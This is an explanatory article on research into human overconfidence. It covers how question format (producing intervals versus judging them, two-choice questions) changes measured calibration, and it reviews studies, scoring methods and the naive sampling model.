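# How overconfidence depends on the question format: producing intervals versus judging them

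## What ways of asking are being compared, and what counts as overconfidence?

In research on judgment, overconfidence means being surer of one's beliefs than their accuracy warrants. Psychologists measure it by asking people many factual questions, collecting a probability with each answer, and counting how many answers are right. How much overconfidence they find depends heavily on how they ask. When people name a range that they are 90% sure contains some unknown number, such as the length of the Nile, the range contains the true number less than half the time, according to *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008). When people choose between two answers, or state the probability that a ready-made range is right, they are usually much less overconfident. Researchers use the term *format dependence* when questions that are logically about the same belief produce different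 measured overconfidence. It matters to anyone who collects forecasts, including those who survey researchers about when AI will reach some milestone, because they have to choose a wording.

### One belief, five questions

*Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* (Hansson, Juslin and Winman, 2003) uses the population of Burma as its example. A judge (the person who gives the estimates) might have only a rough idea of the figure, putting 25% of her probability below 25 million and 75% below 60 million. A *fractile* is a value with a stated share of the probability below it, so 25 million is her 25% fractile and 60 million is her 75% fractile. Here is what she should answer in each format.

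| Format | Question | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two-choice question ("half-range") | Does Burma have more or fewer than 60 million inhabitants? How sure are you, from 50% to 100%? | Fewer, 75% |
| True-or-false statement ("full-range") | "Burma has more than 25 million inhabitants." How probable is it, from 0% to 100%, that this is true? | 75% |
| Interval production | Between which two numbers are you 50% sure that the population lies? | 25 and 60 million |
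| Interval evaluation | "Burma has between 25 and 60 million inhabitants." How probable is it that this is true? | 50% |
| Separate fractile questions | Name a number such that the population has a 25% chance of being lower. Now do the same for 75%. | 25 million, then 60 million |

All five answers can be read from a single curve, F(x), which is the probability she gives to Burma having x million inhabitants or fewer. Here F(25) = 0.25 and F(60) = 0.75. In the two-choice and true-or-false questions, she gets a value of x and states F(x) or 1 − F(x). In interval evaluation, she gets two values of x and states the difference, F(60) − F(25) = 0.50. In interval production and the fractile questions, she gets the probability and states x. Because the curve always rises, it makes no difference in principle whether the questioner supplies x or the probability.

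The endpoints of her 90% interval are her 5% and 95% fractiles, which the two numbers above don't determine. If her beliefs follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the interval runs from about 13 million to about 113 million. If we show her that range a week later and ask how probable it is that Burma's population falls inside it, she should say 90%. If she says 65%, at least one of her two answers misstates what she believes.

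Many different ranges hold 50% of her probability, so researchers usually mean the central one, which leaves 25% below it and 25% above it. Most two-choice questions in the literature compare two things (does Finland or Zambia have the larger population?), so the answers depend on beliefs about both. The Burma version involves only one quantity so that the formats correspond exactly.

### Scoring the answers

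A single answer can't show that a judge is overconfident. If she gives a statement a 75% chance of being true and it turns out to be false, it may be one of the 25 in 100 such statements she expected to be false. A judge has good *calibration* if about 70% of the many statements to which she gives 70% are true, and likewise at every other level. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) sets out this definition in a review of the early experiments. Good calibration doesn't require knowledge. Someone who answers every two-choice question by tossing a coin and always states 50% is perfectly calibrated, but her answers are uninformative.

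The usual summary is the *overconfidence score*, which is mean confidence minus the proportion of correct answers. A negative score means underconfidence. Suppose a judge answers 20 two-choice questions, stating 60% confidence on five of them, 80% on ten and 100% on five. Her mean confidence is 80%. If 13 of her answers are right, her proportion correct is 65% and her score is 0.80 − 0.65 = 0.15.

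For intervals, the proportion correct is replaced by the *hit rate*, the share of a judge's intervals that contain the true value. If she produces twenty 90% intervals and nine contain the true value, her hit rate is 45% and her overconfidence score is 0.90 − 0.45 = 0.45. For interval evaluation, Hansson and colleagues subtract the hit rate from the average probability the judge assigned to the intervals.

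Someone can score zero and still be badly calibrated, for example by getting eight out of ten answers right when she states 60% confidence and eight out of ten when she states 100%. The range of possible scores also depends on the format. A set of 90% intervals can never score below −0.10, however wide they are, but it can score as high as 0.90. On two-choice questions, blind guessing gets about half the answers right, so a score much above 0.50 requires misleading questions. The gap in scores between formats can therefore be larger than the difference in how well people recognize what they don't know.

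Question formats also differ in the kind of overconfidence they measure. Moore and Healy distinguish overestimating one's own performance, placing oneself too high relative to others, and being too certain that one's beliefs are accurate, which they call *overprecision*. Intervals that are too narrow show overprecision directly, but two-choice questions mix it with overestimation. For example, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people in a 1977 experiment whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone. A person who is too sure of "liqueur" is too certain of a belief and also expects too high a score on the quiz. Nobody can separate the two on a single item, because being too sure that one has picked the wrong answer would mean being too sure of the other one.

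### The early studies

Work on intervals starts with Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa's *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*, drafted in 1969 and published in 1982. Their subjects, mostly Harvard business students who knew the basics of decision analysis, gave fractiles for ten quantities, such as American egg production in 1965. Half of the true values should have fallen between the 25% and 75% fractiles. Block and Harper (1991) report in *Overconfidence in Estimation* that about a third did. Andrew Gelman calculates in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025) that, assuming a bell curve, a range that catches 33% of true values has to become a bit more than one and a half times as wide to catch 50%.

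Overconfidence was worse in the tails. One group gave 1% and 99% fractiles, which should leave 2% of true values outside, but 46% fell outside. Another group gave the minimum and maximum *possible* values, and 47% still fell outside. Alpert and Raiffa then showed other groups their results and urged them to "Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!" In two of those groups, the share of true values outside the 98% range fell from 39% to 23%, still far above 2%.

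By 1976 Lichtenstein and colleagues had tabulated many such studies and called the narrowness "nearly universal". Weather forecasters were an exception. Their 75% ranges for the next day's high temperature contained the true value 73% of the time in one experiment and 79% in another. Block and Harper later asked students for 50% ranges. These contained the true value 49% of the time for things the students had seen for themselves, such as the number of spokes on a bicycle wheel, but only 29% of the time for unfamiliar quantities, such as the area of Singapore. So people can produce well-calibrated intervals, at least for things they know well.

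Two-choice tests also seemed to show overconfidence. In 1973 Hazard and Peterson had forty members of the armed forces answer fifty questions, such as whether *Playboy* or *Time* had the larger circulation in 1970. Lichtenstein repeated the test on the staff of a research institute, and Phillips and Wright tried other questions on British students. The results looked very similar, with gross overconfidence in all three studies. This suggested that people in general think they know more than they do, and that the question format matters little.

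### How much of the two-choice result was real?

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the *hard-easy effect*. In 1962 Oskamp had clinical psychologists, trainees and undergraduates judge from personality-test profiles whether a hospital patient was a psychiatric or a medical case. The undergraduates at first got 70% right with a mean confidence of 78%. But on the easy profiles all the groups were underconfident, with 87% right and a mean confidence of 83%. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found in 1977 that the switch from overconfidence to underconfidence comes at about 75% correct. Psychologists built several theories of confidence on the hard-easy effect.

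Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, argue that much of the effect is an artefact of measurement. One source is random error in the numbers people state. Suppose a judge knows nothing about a set of questions, so her true confidence is 50%, but random error moves the number she states by ten points either way. The scale stops at 50%, so she says 60% when the error is upward and still says 50% when it is downward. Her mean stated confidence is 55% and she gets half the answers right, so random error alone gives her an overconfidence score of 0.05. A judge who knows every answer comes out underconfident, because the scale stops at 100% and random error can only lower the number she states, to as little as 90%.

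The same noise distorts results when researchers sort answers by stated confidence. Some answers given at 100% began as beliefs of 90% that noise pushed upward, so fewer than 100% of the answers in that group are right. This is *regression toward the mean*: cases picked for an extreme value on one noisy measure tend to be less extreme on any other measure that is only loosely related to it. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu made this point in 1994. Moore and Healy apply similar reasoning to scores on a whole quiz. Someone who expects to get five out of ten, gets two, and has only a rough idea of how she did will sensibly guess three or four. She overestimates her score without any bias in her reasoning, and on an easy quiz the same reasoning would make her guess too low.

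Another problem is arithmetical. The overconfidence score is confidence minus the proportion correct, so plotting the score against the proportion correct puts the same quantity on both axes. Juslin and colleagues imagine four people whose true confidence and true accuracy are both 75%. By chance, two of them get 80% right and two get 70%. The first two then score −0.05 and the other two +0.05, which produces a hard-easy effect even though all four are perfectly calibrated.

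None of this explains why the *average* two-choice test showed overconfidence, which critics blamed on the choice of questions. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, and Juslin, separately, argued that people answer general-knowledge questions using cues that usually work. Asked whether New York or Rome is farther north, most people will reason from climate, which is a decent guide for most pairs of cities. It misleads them here because Rome is farther north, and that makes the pair a good quiz question. A test-writer who likes surprising facts will include too many such questions. People's confidence then reflects how well the cue works in general, but their accuracy is lower because the cue fails more often on the test. Lichtenstein and colleagues had themselves warned in 1976 that "deceptive" items make perfect calibration impossible.

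The remedy is to define a domain, such as all German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, and draw the questions from it at random. The early studies that did so found overconfidence scores near zero. Griffin and Tversky objected in 1992 that these random sets were easier. In the study by Gigerenzer and colleagues, people got 72% right on the city questions and 53% on the general-knowledge ones, so the hard-easy effect could account for the whole difference in overconfidence.

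Juslin and colleagues gathered 130 independent sets of results from two-choice questions, 95 with selected questions and 35 with randomly drawn ones. Mean confidence was 73% in both groups, but people got 64% of the selected questions right and 72% of the random ones, which gives overconfidence scores of 0.09 and 0.01. When the comparison was limited to hard sets, matched so that people got 65% right in each group, the scores were 0.10 for selected sets and 0.05 for random ones. Difficulty alone therefore does not explain the difference, though people were still somewhat overconfident on the hard random sets.

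They also tried to remove the artefacts from 17 random sets from their own laboratory. They estimated the effect of random error in the stated numbers and removed it. Following Klayman and colleagues (1999), they measured accuracy on one half of the questions and overconfidence on the other, so that the same proportion correct did not enter both measures. Before the corrections, the overconfidence score fell by about six points for every ten-point rise in accuracy. Afterwards it fell by two, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

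This case is strong but has some weaknesses. The margin of error on that last figure is wide enough to allow a fair-sized hard-easy effect, and the authors urge caution about applying one correction on top of another. About half of the random sets came from their own laboratory. They stress that they found no study with random questions, more than 75% correct and significant overconfidence, but they also say that noise lowers scores in that range, so it could mask a mild real bias. Later tests have not all supported the theory, either. *Recognition judgments and the performance of the recognition heuristic* (Hoffrage, 2011) was meant to test question sampling against the hard-easy effect, but two randomly drawn sets that should have differed in difficulty did not. Still, the average score of 0.01 is hard to reconcile with the idea that people are overconfident about general knowledge as a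 whole.

The data that Juslin and colleagues reviewed all came from two-choice questions, though they stress that the same artefacts arise in many other kinds of experiment. They note that two studies published the year before had found markedly more overconfidence when people produced intervals. They attribute most of that difference to how random error in judgment affects each format, and a modest part to anchoring, the habit of starting from a first guess and adjusting it too little. To compare the formats fairly, researchers have to hold the questions constant. If one group produces intervals for unusual cases chosen by a quiz writer while another answers two-choice questions about ordinary cases, the difference in scores may come from the questions alone. Later experiments therefore draw questions at random from a defined domain. Hansson and colleagues, for example, had a computer pick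 countries from a United Nations list of 188. Overconfidence scores on two-choice questions drawn this way are close to zero, which provides a baseline, so a large score for intervals about the same countries must have some explanation other than trick questions.

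## How much does overconfidence change with the way of asking?

*Overconfidence: It Depends on How, What, and Whom You Ask* (Klayman, Soll and colleagues, 1999) compared two-choice questions with intervals, using questions drawn at random from many domains, such as life expectancy in different countries. Across three experiments, people were only modestly overconfident on two-choice questions. But when they gave 90% intervals, fewer than 45% of the true answers fell inside, so they missed more than five times as often as they should have. Intervals were also too narrow in the experiment behind *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd* (2024), where people gave 90% intervals twice for each quantity and the average hit rate was between about 30% and 35% both times.

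Overconfidence also depends on what the questions are about. After Klayman and colleagues removed the statistical artefacts behind the hard-easy effect, people were still overconfident in some domains and underconfident in others, but difficulty didn't explain which. That supports the critics of the hard-easy effect. It is harder to reconcile with the theory that misleading quiz questions cause overconfidence. If they were the only cause, random questions should produce good calibration in every domain. People may instead trust their cues too much in some domains and too little in others.

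"Whom" refers to stable differences between people, on which later studies disagree.

Juslin, Wennerholm and Olsson also found format dependence in 1999, using a slightly different comparison. According to Hansson and colleagues, they contrasted produced intervals with judgments of the probability that a quantity lies above or below a single value, such as the probability that Burma has more than 75 million inhabitants. In later data from Juslin and Persson (2002), overconfidence was close to zero on two-choice questions, slight on true-or-false statements and extreme for produced intervals.

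But these comparisons change two things at once, and either could explain the gap. Someone who produces an interval has to name numbers instead of judging a probability. She also has to get both ends of the curve right, while the other questions involve only one point on it.

### Judging the same intervals

One way to isolate the effect of the question format is to keep the intervals the same and change only the task. Hansson and colleagues did this first, in a small experiment in 2003. *Subjective Probability Intervals* (Winman, Hansson and Juslin, 2004) then reported two experiments that compared producing intervals with judging the probability that the same intervals contained the true value. Overconfidence almost disappeared when people judged the intervals.

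The improvement comes from a change in the probability people give their intervals. Suppose a set of 90% intervals has a hit rate of 45%. Showing people the intervals again doesn't make them any wider, so the hit rate is still 45%. The overconfidence score can fall to near zero only if people now give these intervals a probability of around 45%. So being asked a different question is enough for them to see that the ranges are too narrow, without learning anything new about Burma.

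The different ranges of possible scores on intervals and two-choice questions cannot explain the improvement either, because the intervals and the hit rate are identical here and only the stated probability changes.

Telling someone who wants a 90% interval that hers deserves 45% confidence doesn't help her much. Winman and colleagues therefore proposed a procedure called ADINA ("adaptive interval adjustment"), which uses probability judgments to build the interval. Here is how it would work for the judge from the Burma example, again assuming that her beliefs follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

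1. The program has a target of 90%. It offers her the range from 25 to 60 million and asks how probable it is that the population falls inside. She says 50%.
2. That is below the target, so the program widens the range to between 20 and 75 million. She says about 70%.
3. It widens the range again, to between 10 and 150 million. She says 96%, which is too high.
4. It narrows the range to between 13 and 113 million. She says 90%, and the program stops.

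She never has to name an endpoint, and the final range will be as well calibrated as her probability judgments. If they are slightly overconfident, the range will be slightly too narrow.

The stopping rule also introduces a bias, because people's stated probabilities vary somewhat from one occasion to the next. A program that starts with a narrow range and keeps widening it will tend to stop on an answer that happened to be too high, for the same reason that extreme scores regress toward the mean. Asking about the final range again later could reduce this bias. The judge also doesn't learn the true answer or how often her ranges miss it, so there is little reason to expect her to give wider ranges the next time she has to name one herself.

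### One range or two separate ends

A much simpler change also reduces overconfidence. Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, asked some people for an 80% interval in the usual way, as two numbers they were 80% sure the answer lay between. They asked others for each end separately, as a number they were 90% sure was too low and a number they were 90% sure was too high. With 10% left on each side, both requests are for the same interval.

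In Soll and Klayman's first experiment, the single ranges contained the true answer 39% of the time, and the ranges made from separate ends contained it 57% of the time. Overconfidence fell from 41 percentage points to 23. This is a large gain from rewording a question, but more than half of the overconfidence remained. They also tried asking for a middle estimate, a value that the answer was equally likely to be above or below, which improved calibration further.

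"Interval production" is really more than one format. People produce numbers in both versions, but overconfidence is nearly twice as high in one as in the other. The overconfidence a study finds in people's intervals therefore depends partly on how the researchers phrased the request.

Afterwards, Soll and Klayman asked participants how many of their 50 intervals contained the right answer. The intervals were meant to be right 80% of the time, which would be 40 of them. Participants guessed 31 on average, and the real number was 24. People apparently don't believe that 80% of their 80% intervals are right, but they still overestimate how many are. In other studies, too, the guesses fell between the requested confidence level and the actual hit rate. Looking back over a whole set of intervals therefore removes part of the overconfidence, whereas judging intervals one at a time removed nearly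 all of it in the experiments by Winman and colleagues.

### Random error or a real bias?

A low hit rate doesn't by itself show that people's intervals are too narrow on average. Soll and Klayman give an example. Suppose that what a judge knows about the date of some event justifies an 80% interval from 1800 to 1840. She has no bias, but she is a bit erratic, so half of the time she makes the range too narrow and half of the time she makes it too wide by the same amount. If her beliefs follow a bell curve, her hit rate will depend on the size of the error like this:

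| Error at each end | Too narrow | Hit rate | Too wide | Hit rate | Average hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 80% |
| 5 years | 1805 to 1835 | 66% | 1795 to 1845 | 89% | 78% |
| 10 years | 1810 to 1830 | 48% | 1790 to 1850 | 95% | 71% |
| 20 years | exactly 1820 | 0% | 1780 to 1860 | 99% | 49% |

Her average range is 40 years wide in every row, which is the correct width, but she looks overconfident in every row except the first. Her mistakes don't cancel because the curve is higher near the middle, so the years she cuts off when she errs inward are more probable than the years she adds when she errs outward.

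Random errors of five years lower her hit rate by two percentage points, and errors of ten years lower it by nine. Even in the last row, where she names either a single year or a range of 80 years, which is absurd, her hit rate is higher than the 39% that Soll and Klayman observed. Random error is therefore unlikely to explain all of the overconfidence, though a more lopsided pattern (many tiny ranges and a few enormous ones) could lower the hit rate further.

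To settle the matter, Soll and Klayman compared how far off people expected to be with how far off they were. The expected error can be calculated from the width of an interval. On a bell curve, someone whose 80% interval is 40 years wide should expect the middle of it to miss the truth by about 12.5 years on average. This expected error is proportional to the width, so it is 9.3 years for a 30-year interval and 15.6 years for a 50-year one, which again average about 12.5. Random errors in width therefore cancel out in this comparison, but not when we count hits.

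The next step is to divide the expected error by the average error people actually made. If the erratic judge misses by 12.5 years on average, the ratio is 1, and her intervals are as wide as they should be, despite her disappointing hit rate. If she misses by 31 years on average, the ratio is 0.4, so her intervals are only 40% as wide as her knowledge warrants. This method distinguishes being erratic from being biased, but it requires an assumption about the shape of people's beliefs, since an interval gives only two points on the curve.

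Soll and Klayman found that random variation in width contributed to the overconfidence, but the main cause was that the intervals were systematically too narrow, in some cases only 40% of the necessary width. On a bell curve, 80% intervals of that width would contain the truth 39% of the time, even with no random error.

In their second experiment, however, the intervals in two of the five domains were *wider* than they needed to be. This fits what Klayman and colleagues had found about domains, and it makes any single correction risky. Doubling the width of every interval, for example, would improve the intervals in some domains and make those in others worse.

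### Does it help to ask experts?

Most of these experiments put general-knowledge questions to students, who may have known too little. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates: What does expertise buy you?*, tested this with 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology professionals. Everyone gave 90% intervals for 40 quantities, half of them about the university and half about the IT industry. Each group was therefore expert on one half and novice on the other, so general differences between the groups, such as age, couldn't be mistaken for an effect of expertise.

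Half of the questions asked for percentages, such as the share of students who came from San Diego. On these, experts' intervals contained the true value 44% of the time and novices' intervals 41% of the time, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. Experts knew more, and their intervals were better centred on the truth, which raises the hit rate. But their intervals were also narrower, which lowers it, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

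On the other questions, which asked for quantities such as the number of undergraduates, experts did somewhat better than novices, with a hit rate of 43% against 36%. McKenzie and colleagues trace this to the students' ranges for the IT industry questions, which were further from the truth than the professionals' but no wider. The true values for those questions averaged over 27 billion, compared with about 12,000 for the university questions. The researchers suggest that novices struggle to make ranges wide enough for such large numbers, though this is a guess made after seeing the data. The seven-point difference is small compared with the shortfall from 90%, which was more than 45 points for both groups.

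People expect experts to do much better than this. McKenzie and colleagues described the percentage questions to another 136 students and asked them to predict the results. The students expected a hit rate of 48% for novices, which was close to the actual figure, and 75% for experts. They correctly predicted that the experts' intervals would be narrower and closer to the truth. So it makes sense to consult an expert for a better estimate, but not to expect her 90% intervals to contain the true value 90% of the time.

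The weather forecasters' intervals for the next day's temperature were well calibrated, but forecasters make the same kind of judgment every day and soon find out whether they were right. The experts in the San Diego study knew their subject but had no practice at estimating the particular numbers they were asked about. Practice doesn't guarantee calibration, though. When Önkal and colleagues (2003) asked experts to predict exchange rates a day and a week ahead, the experts' 90% intervals contained the actual rate between 40% and 56% of the time, no better than those of well-informed novices. Professional auditors did much better in a 1982 study by Tomassini and colleagues, where their 98% intervals for account balances contained the true figure 93% of the time. But the researchers had trained the auditors in detail on probability distributions and let them revise their answers, so it's hard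 to say how much was due to auditing experience.

### Are some people more overconfident than others?

Klayman and colleagues found that people who were more overconfident on one set of questions also tended to be more overconfident on others, with correlations of around 0.5, so one score accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the other. That is enough to say that people differ consistently in overconfidence, but a person's score in one domain would still predict their score in another poorly.

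Other researchers have found weaker links, particularly between very different tasks. West and Stanovich (1997) compared overconfidence on a general-knowledge test with overconfidence about sliding pennies into a target zone, and found correlations of 0.07 to 0.24. Glaser, Langer and Weber (2005) had people make stock market forecasts twice, two weeks apart, and even then the width of their intervals relative to their accuracy was only weakly consistent.

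More recently, Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2023) reported "strong evidence for stable, individual differences in overconfidence", and Binnendyk and Pennycook (2024) concluded that some people consistently overestimate their abilities. Part of the disagreement may be about what "overconfidence" covers. In Moore and Healy's data, people's overprecision about quiz scores was highly consistent from one quiz to the next, with a reliability of 0.95 (1 is perfect), but reliability was only 0.21 for overestimating their own scores and 0.29 for placing themselves too high relative to others. The 0.95 also comes from a single way of measuring overprecision, so a person who reliably gives narrow answers to one kind of question may not do so when the question changes.

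The evidence on men and women is similarly mixed. Klayman and colleagues found that men were more overconfident than women when they gave intervals, and Soll and Klayman again found a substantial difference. But McKenzie and colleagues found that professionals were less overconfident overall than students, although 65% of the professionals and only 24% of the students were men. The groups differed in many other ways that could explain this result. Studies of financial judgments have also produced conflicting results, and the difference between men and women probably depends on the task.

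Whether overconfidence appears to increase with age depends on the question format. Hansson (2007) reports in *A naïve sampling model of intuitive confidence intervals* that older people were more overconfident than younger people when they produced intervals, but not when they judged probabilities.

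## Why does producing an interval lead to more overconfidence than judging one?

People may use the same memories to judge a probability and to name a range, yet do much worse at naming the range. Juslin, Winman and Hansson built the *naive sampling model* on this idea and set it out in full in *The naïve intuitive statistician* (2007). In the model, people recall a few similar cases and describe them accurately, but naively treat them as if they were the whole population. This does little harm to their probability judgments but makes their ranges much too narrow. A rival explanation is that people don't really believe in their ranges but keep them narrow because a wide range gives the listener so little information.

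### Reasoning from a few remembered cases

Hansson and colleagues describe the model as an algorithm. For the judge who is thinking about Burma, it goes like this:

1. She recalls a fact about Burma, such as that it is in Asia. This gives her a *reference class*, a set of similar cases, which here is the other Asian countries.
2. She recalls a few members of the class whose populations she knows. Suppose that four come to mind, with 10, 30, 50 and 90 million inhabitants.
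3. She reads her answer straight off this sample.
   - *If she is evaluating an interval*, she counts. Two of the four countries have between 25 and 60 million inhabitants, so she gives that range a probability of 50%.
   - *If she is producing a 50% interval*, she uses the 25% and 75% fractiles of her sample. The model fills in the gaps between cases, so the lower end is three-quarters of the way from 10 to 30 million and the upper end is a quarter of the way from 50 to 90 million. Her interval runs from 25 to 60 million.

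The two answers agree here because she used the same four countries for both. We can see why the formats lead to different levels of overconfidence by looking at how such answers turn out over many questions and many samples.

Counting gives the right proportion on average. If 40% of Asian countries have populations in a certain range, each country she recalls at random has a 40% chance of being in that range, so on average 40% of her sample will be. A single judgment can be far off, since with four cases she can only say 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, but the errors cancel out over many questions. In the model, people also answer two-choice and true-or-false questions by counting cases, so it predicts little overconfidence there too.

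Fractiles from a small sample have two problems. A sample of four countries will seldom include the most extreme ones in the class, so it is usually less spread out than the class as a whole. It may also be off-centre, for example because three of the four countries happen to be large. Hansson and colleagues calculate how both problems affect a 50% interval based on four cases. If the sample is centred exactly on the population, the interval covers 39% of the population instead of 50%. If the centre also varies, coverage falls to 34%.

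The 39% is only approximate. It corresponds to an interval three-quarters as wide as it should be, so the usual small-sample correction, n/(n − 1), must have been applied to the width. *Naïve Point Estimation* (Lindskog, Winman and Juslin, 2013) describes it as a correction to the variance, which is the square of the spread. Applying it to the variance would raise the 39% to 44% on a bell curve. The 34% comes from a simulation and doesn't depend on the correction.

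### How overconfident should people be?

The "100%" interval is the easiest case to work out exactly. In the model it runs from the smallest to the largest of the n cases that the judge recalls, so it misses only if Burma is smaller or larger than all of them. If Burma and the n recalled countries are all random draws from the same continuous distribution, each of these n + 1 countries is equally likely to be the smallest, and each is equally likely to be the largest. The chance that Burma is one or the other is therefore 2/(n + 1), and the chance that it falls inside the interval is

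1 − 2/(n + 1) = (n − 1)/(n + 1).

With three cases that is 50%, and with five it is 67%. She would need 19 cases to reach 90%. When Hansson and colleagues simulated the model on the real populations of 188 countries, the 100% intervals based on three cases also contained about half of the targets.

For lower levels of confidence, the answer depends on the shape of the distribution. If the population is spread evenly over its range, the expected hit rate is simply the requested confidence multiplied by (n − 1)/(n + 1):

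| Cases recalled | 100% interval | 90% interval | 80% interval | 50% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 45% | 40% | 25% |
| 4 | 60% | 54% | 48% | 30% |
| 5 | 67% | 60% | 53% | 33% |
| 7 | 75% | 68% | 60% | 38% |

These figures roughly match experimental results. Klayman and colleagues found hit rates just under 45% for 90% intervals, and Soll and Klayman found 39% for 80% intervals, both close to the row for three cases. Lindskog and colleagues put short-term memory capacity at about four items, give or take two. But real quantities are rarely spread evenly, so we shouldn't give much weight to how closely the numbers match.

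Suppose that someone else judges the 100% interval, using n cases of her own. Each of her cases is a new draw from the same distribution, just as Burma is, so each is as likely as Burma to fall inside the interval. With n = 3, she gives the interval a probability of 50% on average, and its hit rate is also 50%. She is not overconfident, although she knows no more than the person who produced the interval and reasons in the same way.

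This only works if she recalls different cases from the three that defined the interval. If she used those three again, all of them would lie inside it, so she would say 100% and the format effect would disappear.

### Students judging other students' intervals

Hansson and colleagues tested the model in 2003 on 40 students. Twenty of them each produced 120 intervals for the populations of randomly chosen countries, with 40 intervals at each of three confidence levels (50%, 75% and 100%). Each of the other twenty then judged the 120 intervals of one student in the first group, on a scale from 0% to 100% in steps of ten.

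The producers were significantly more overconfident than the evaluators, as the model predicts. After judging 120 intervals, the evaluators produced their own for the same countries and were about as overconfident as the producers had been, so judging intervals had evidently not taught them to make wider ones.

But the evaluators were still overconfident by about 0.1 on average, while the basic model predicts almost no overconfidence. It predicts slight overconfidence about 100% intervals, because Burma can never be among the countries that a judge recalls to estimate Burma's population. To explain the rest, Hansson and colleagues suggest that the two groups tended to think of the same countries. This seems plausible, since most people asked about Asia will think of China and India. The overlap needn't be large. A 100% interval based on three cases has a hit rate of 50%. If a fifth of an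 evaluator's cases came from the sample behind that interval, she would give it a probability of 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 50% = 60%, which is ten points too high.

This explanation came after the result was known. If the overlap can take any value, the model can fit any amount of overconfidence in evaluation between zero and the amount in production. Someone would have to measure which cases people recall before the model could predict that amount.

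### Does short-term memory set the limit?

In 2003 Hansson and colleagues thought that the size of the sample depended on how many cases a person knows, so experts might produce better intervals. They later attributed the limit to short-term memory instead. A person can hold only a few cases in mind at once, no matter how many she has stored, so learning more cases shouldn't improve her intervals.

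*Probability Intervals and Sample Constraints* (Hansson, Juslin and Winman, 2004) tested this by teaching 26 people the incomes of 136 invented companies. Half went through the equivalent of the whole list four times, and half went through it twice. Those with more training gave more correct incomes, but their intervals were no better calibrated. The model fitted both groups best with a sample of five cases. With only 13 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement in calibration. The two groups' intervals also differed in width, which the model doesn't predict.

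A memory limit would also help explain why the experts studied by McKenzie and colleagues had hit rates so close to those of novices. An expert can pick a better reference class, such as "large public universities in California" instead of "universities", whose cases are more alike and closer to the truth. Her interval will then be narrower and better centred. But the formula for the hit rate, (n − 1)/(n + 1), depends only on the number of cases recalled, not on how spread out they are, so if she still recalls only four, her hit rate stays the same.

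Differences between people provide more direct evidence. Kaesler, Welsh and Semmler (2016), in *Predicting Overprecision in Range Estimation*, describe a 2008 experiment by Hansson, Juslin and Winman, again with invented companies. People with a longer *digit span*, who could repeat back longer strings of digits, were less overconfident in their 80% intervals. The share of company figures that they had learned correctly made no difference. The best predictor of overconfidence was how much their correctly remembered figures varied. People whose remembered figures varied little were almost twice as overconfident as the rest, so the contents of long-term memory also seem to matter.

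Kaesler and colleagues then looked for the same link in general knowledge, asking 49 people for 80% intervals on 20 questions about geography, sport, business and history. About 30% of the intervals contained the correct answer, and digit span had almost no correlation with overconfidence (−0.06).

This failure to replicate is only weak evidence against the original finding. With 49 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a modest effect. The 2008 digit-span test also had people put items in sequence, so it may have measured the ability to work with information as well as to hold it. Nobody controlled what the participants already knew about the topics, which could have hidden the influence of memory capacity.

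People with longer digit spans tended to give wider intervals, as the model predicts, though the correlation (−0.27) was not significant. Kaesler and colleagues write that the relationship ran in the opposite direction to the prediction, but they ranked the widest interval as 1, so a negative correlation is what the model predicts.

### Do people just prefer a useful answer?

The rival explanation is that people who give estimates trade accuracy against informativeness because their listeners want both, as Yaniv and Foster (1997) argue in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*. For example, if a friend asks when you will arrive, "some time this evening" is very likely to be true but not much help. Listeners can tell at once whether an estimate is informative, but often find out only much later whether it was accurate. Teigen (2022) points out in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*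 that a narrow range can also make the speaker look more expert.

Listeners do seem to prefer narrow estimates, sometimes even when they are wrong. In an earlier study, Yaniv and Foster gave people two estimates of the number of countries in the United Nations in 1987, "140 to 150" and "50 to 300", and told them that the right answer was 159. Ninety percent thought the first estimate was better, although only the second included 159.

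In a 1997 study, three groups of about 44 people answered the same 42 questions. One group chose from ready-made ranges of different widths, as if answering a friend in casual conversation. Another gave 95% intervals, and the third gave a best guess and a plus-or-minus error. The 95% intervals contained the truth 43% of the time and were not significantly wider than the other two groups' ranges, so asking for 95% confidence apparently did little to widen them.

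Yaniv and Foster also calculated how much wider each person's intervals would have to be to contain the truth 95% of the time. The median factor was 17, and even the best person needed a factor of five. If someone estimates the population of the United States at 200 to 260 million, widening that range by a factor of five gives 80 to 380 million, and a factor of 17 gives a range from below zero to 740 million. People are understandably reluctant to give such answers.

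Although the ranges were narrow, people gave wider ones for the questions on which they made larger errors, with an average correlation of 0.76 in the group that gave 95% intervals. Yaniv and Foster therefore suggest reading a range as a sign of how large the error is likely to be, rather than as a set of limits.

This account can explain format dependence too. When someone asks for a range, "60 to 80 million" is more informative than "50 to 100 million" because it rules out more possibilities. When someone asks how probable it is that the population lies between 60 and 80 million, "90%" is no more informative than "50%" because both answers are equally specific. Trying to be informative therefore leads people to give narrower ranges, but not to state higher probabilities. If this is right, people's beliefs might be well calibrated even though their intervals are not.

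Some of the best evidence that people's intervals misreport their confidence comes from Teigen and Jørgensen (2005), *When 90% confidence intervals are 50% certain*. Across five experiments, people gave intervals of much the same width whether they were asked for high or low confidence. Teigen reports that software developers, too, gave equally wide intervals for 90%, 75% and 50% confidence. People also thought their 90% intervals were far less than 90% likely to be right, sometimes giving them a probability of 50% or less. But the intervals contained the correct answer even less often than that, as in Soll and Klayman's experiments, so misreporting can't explain all of the overconfidence.

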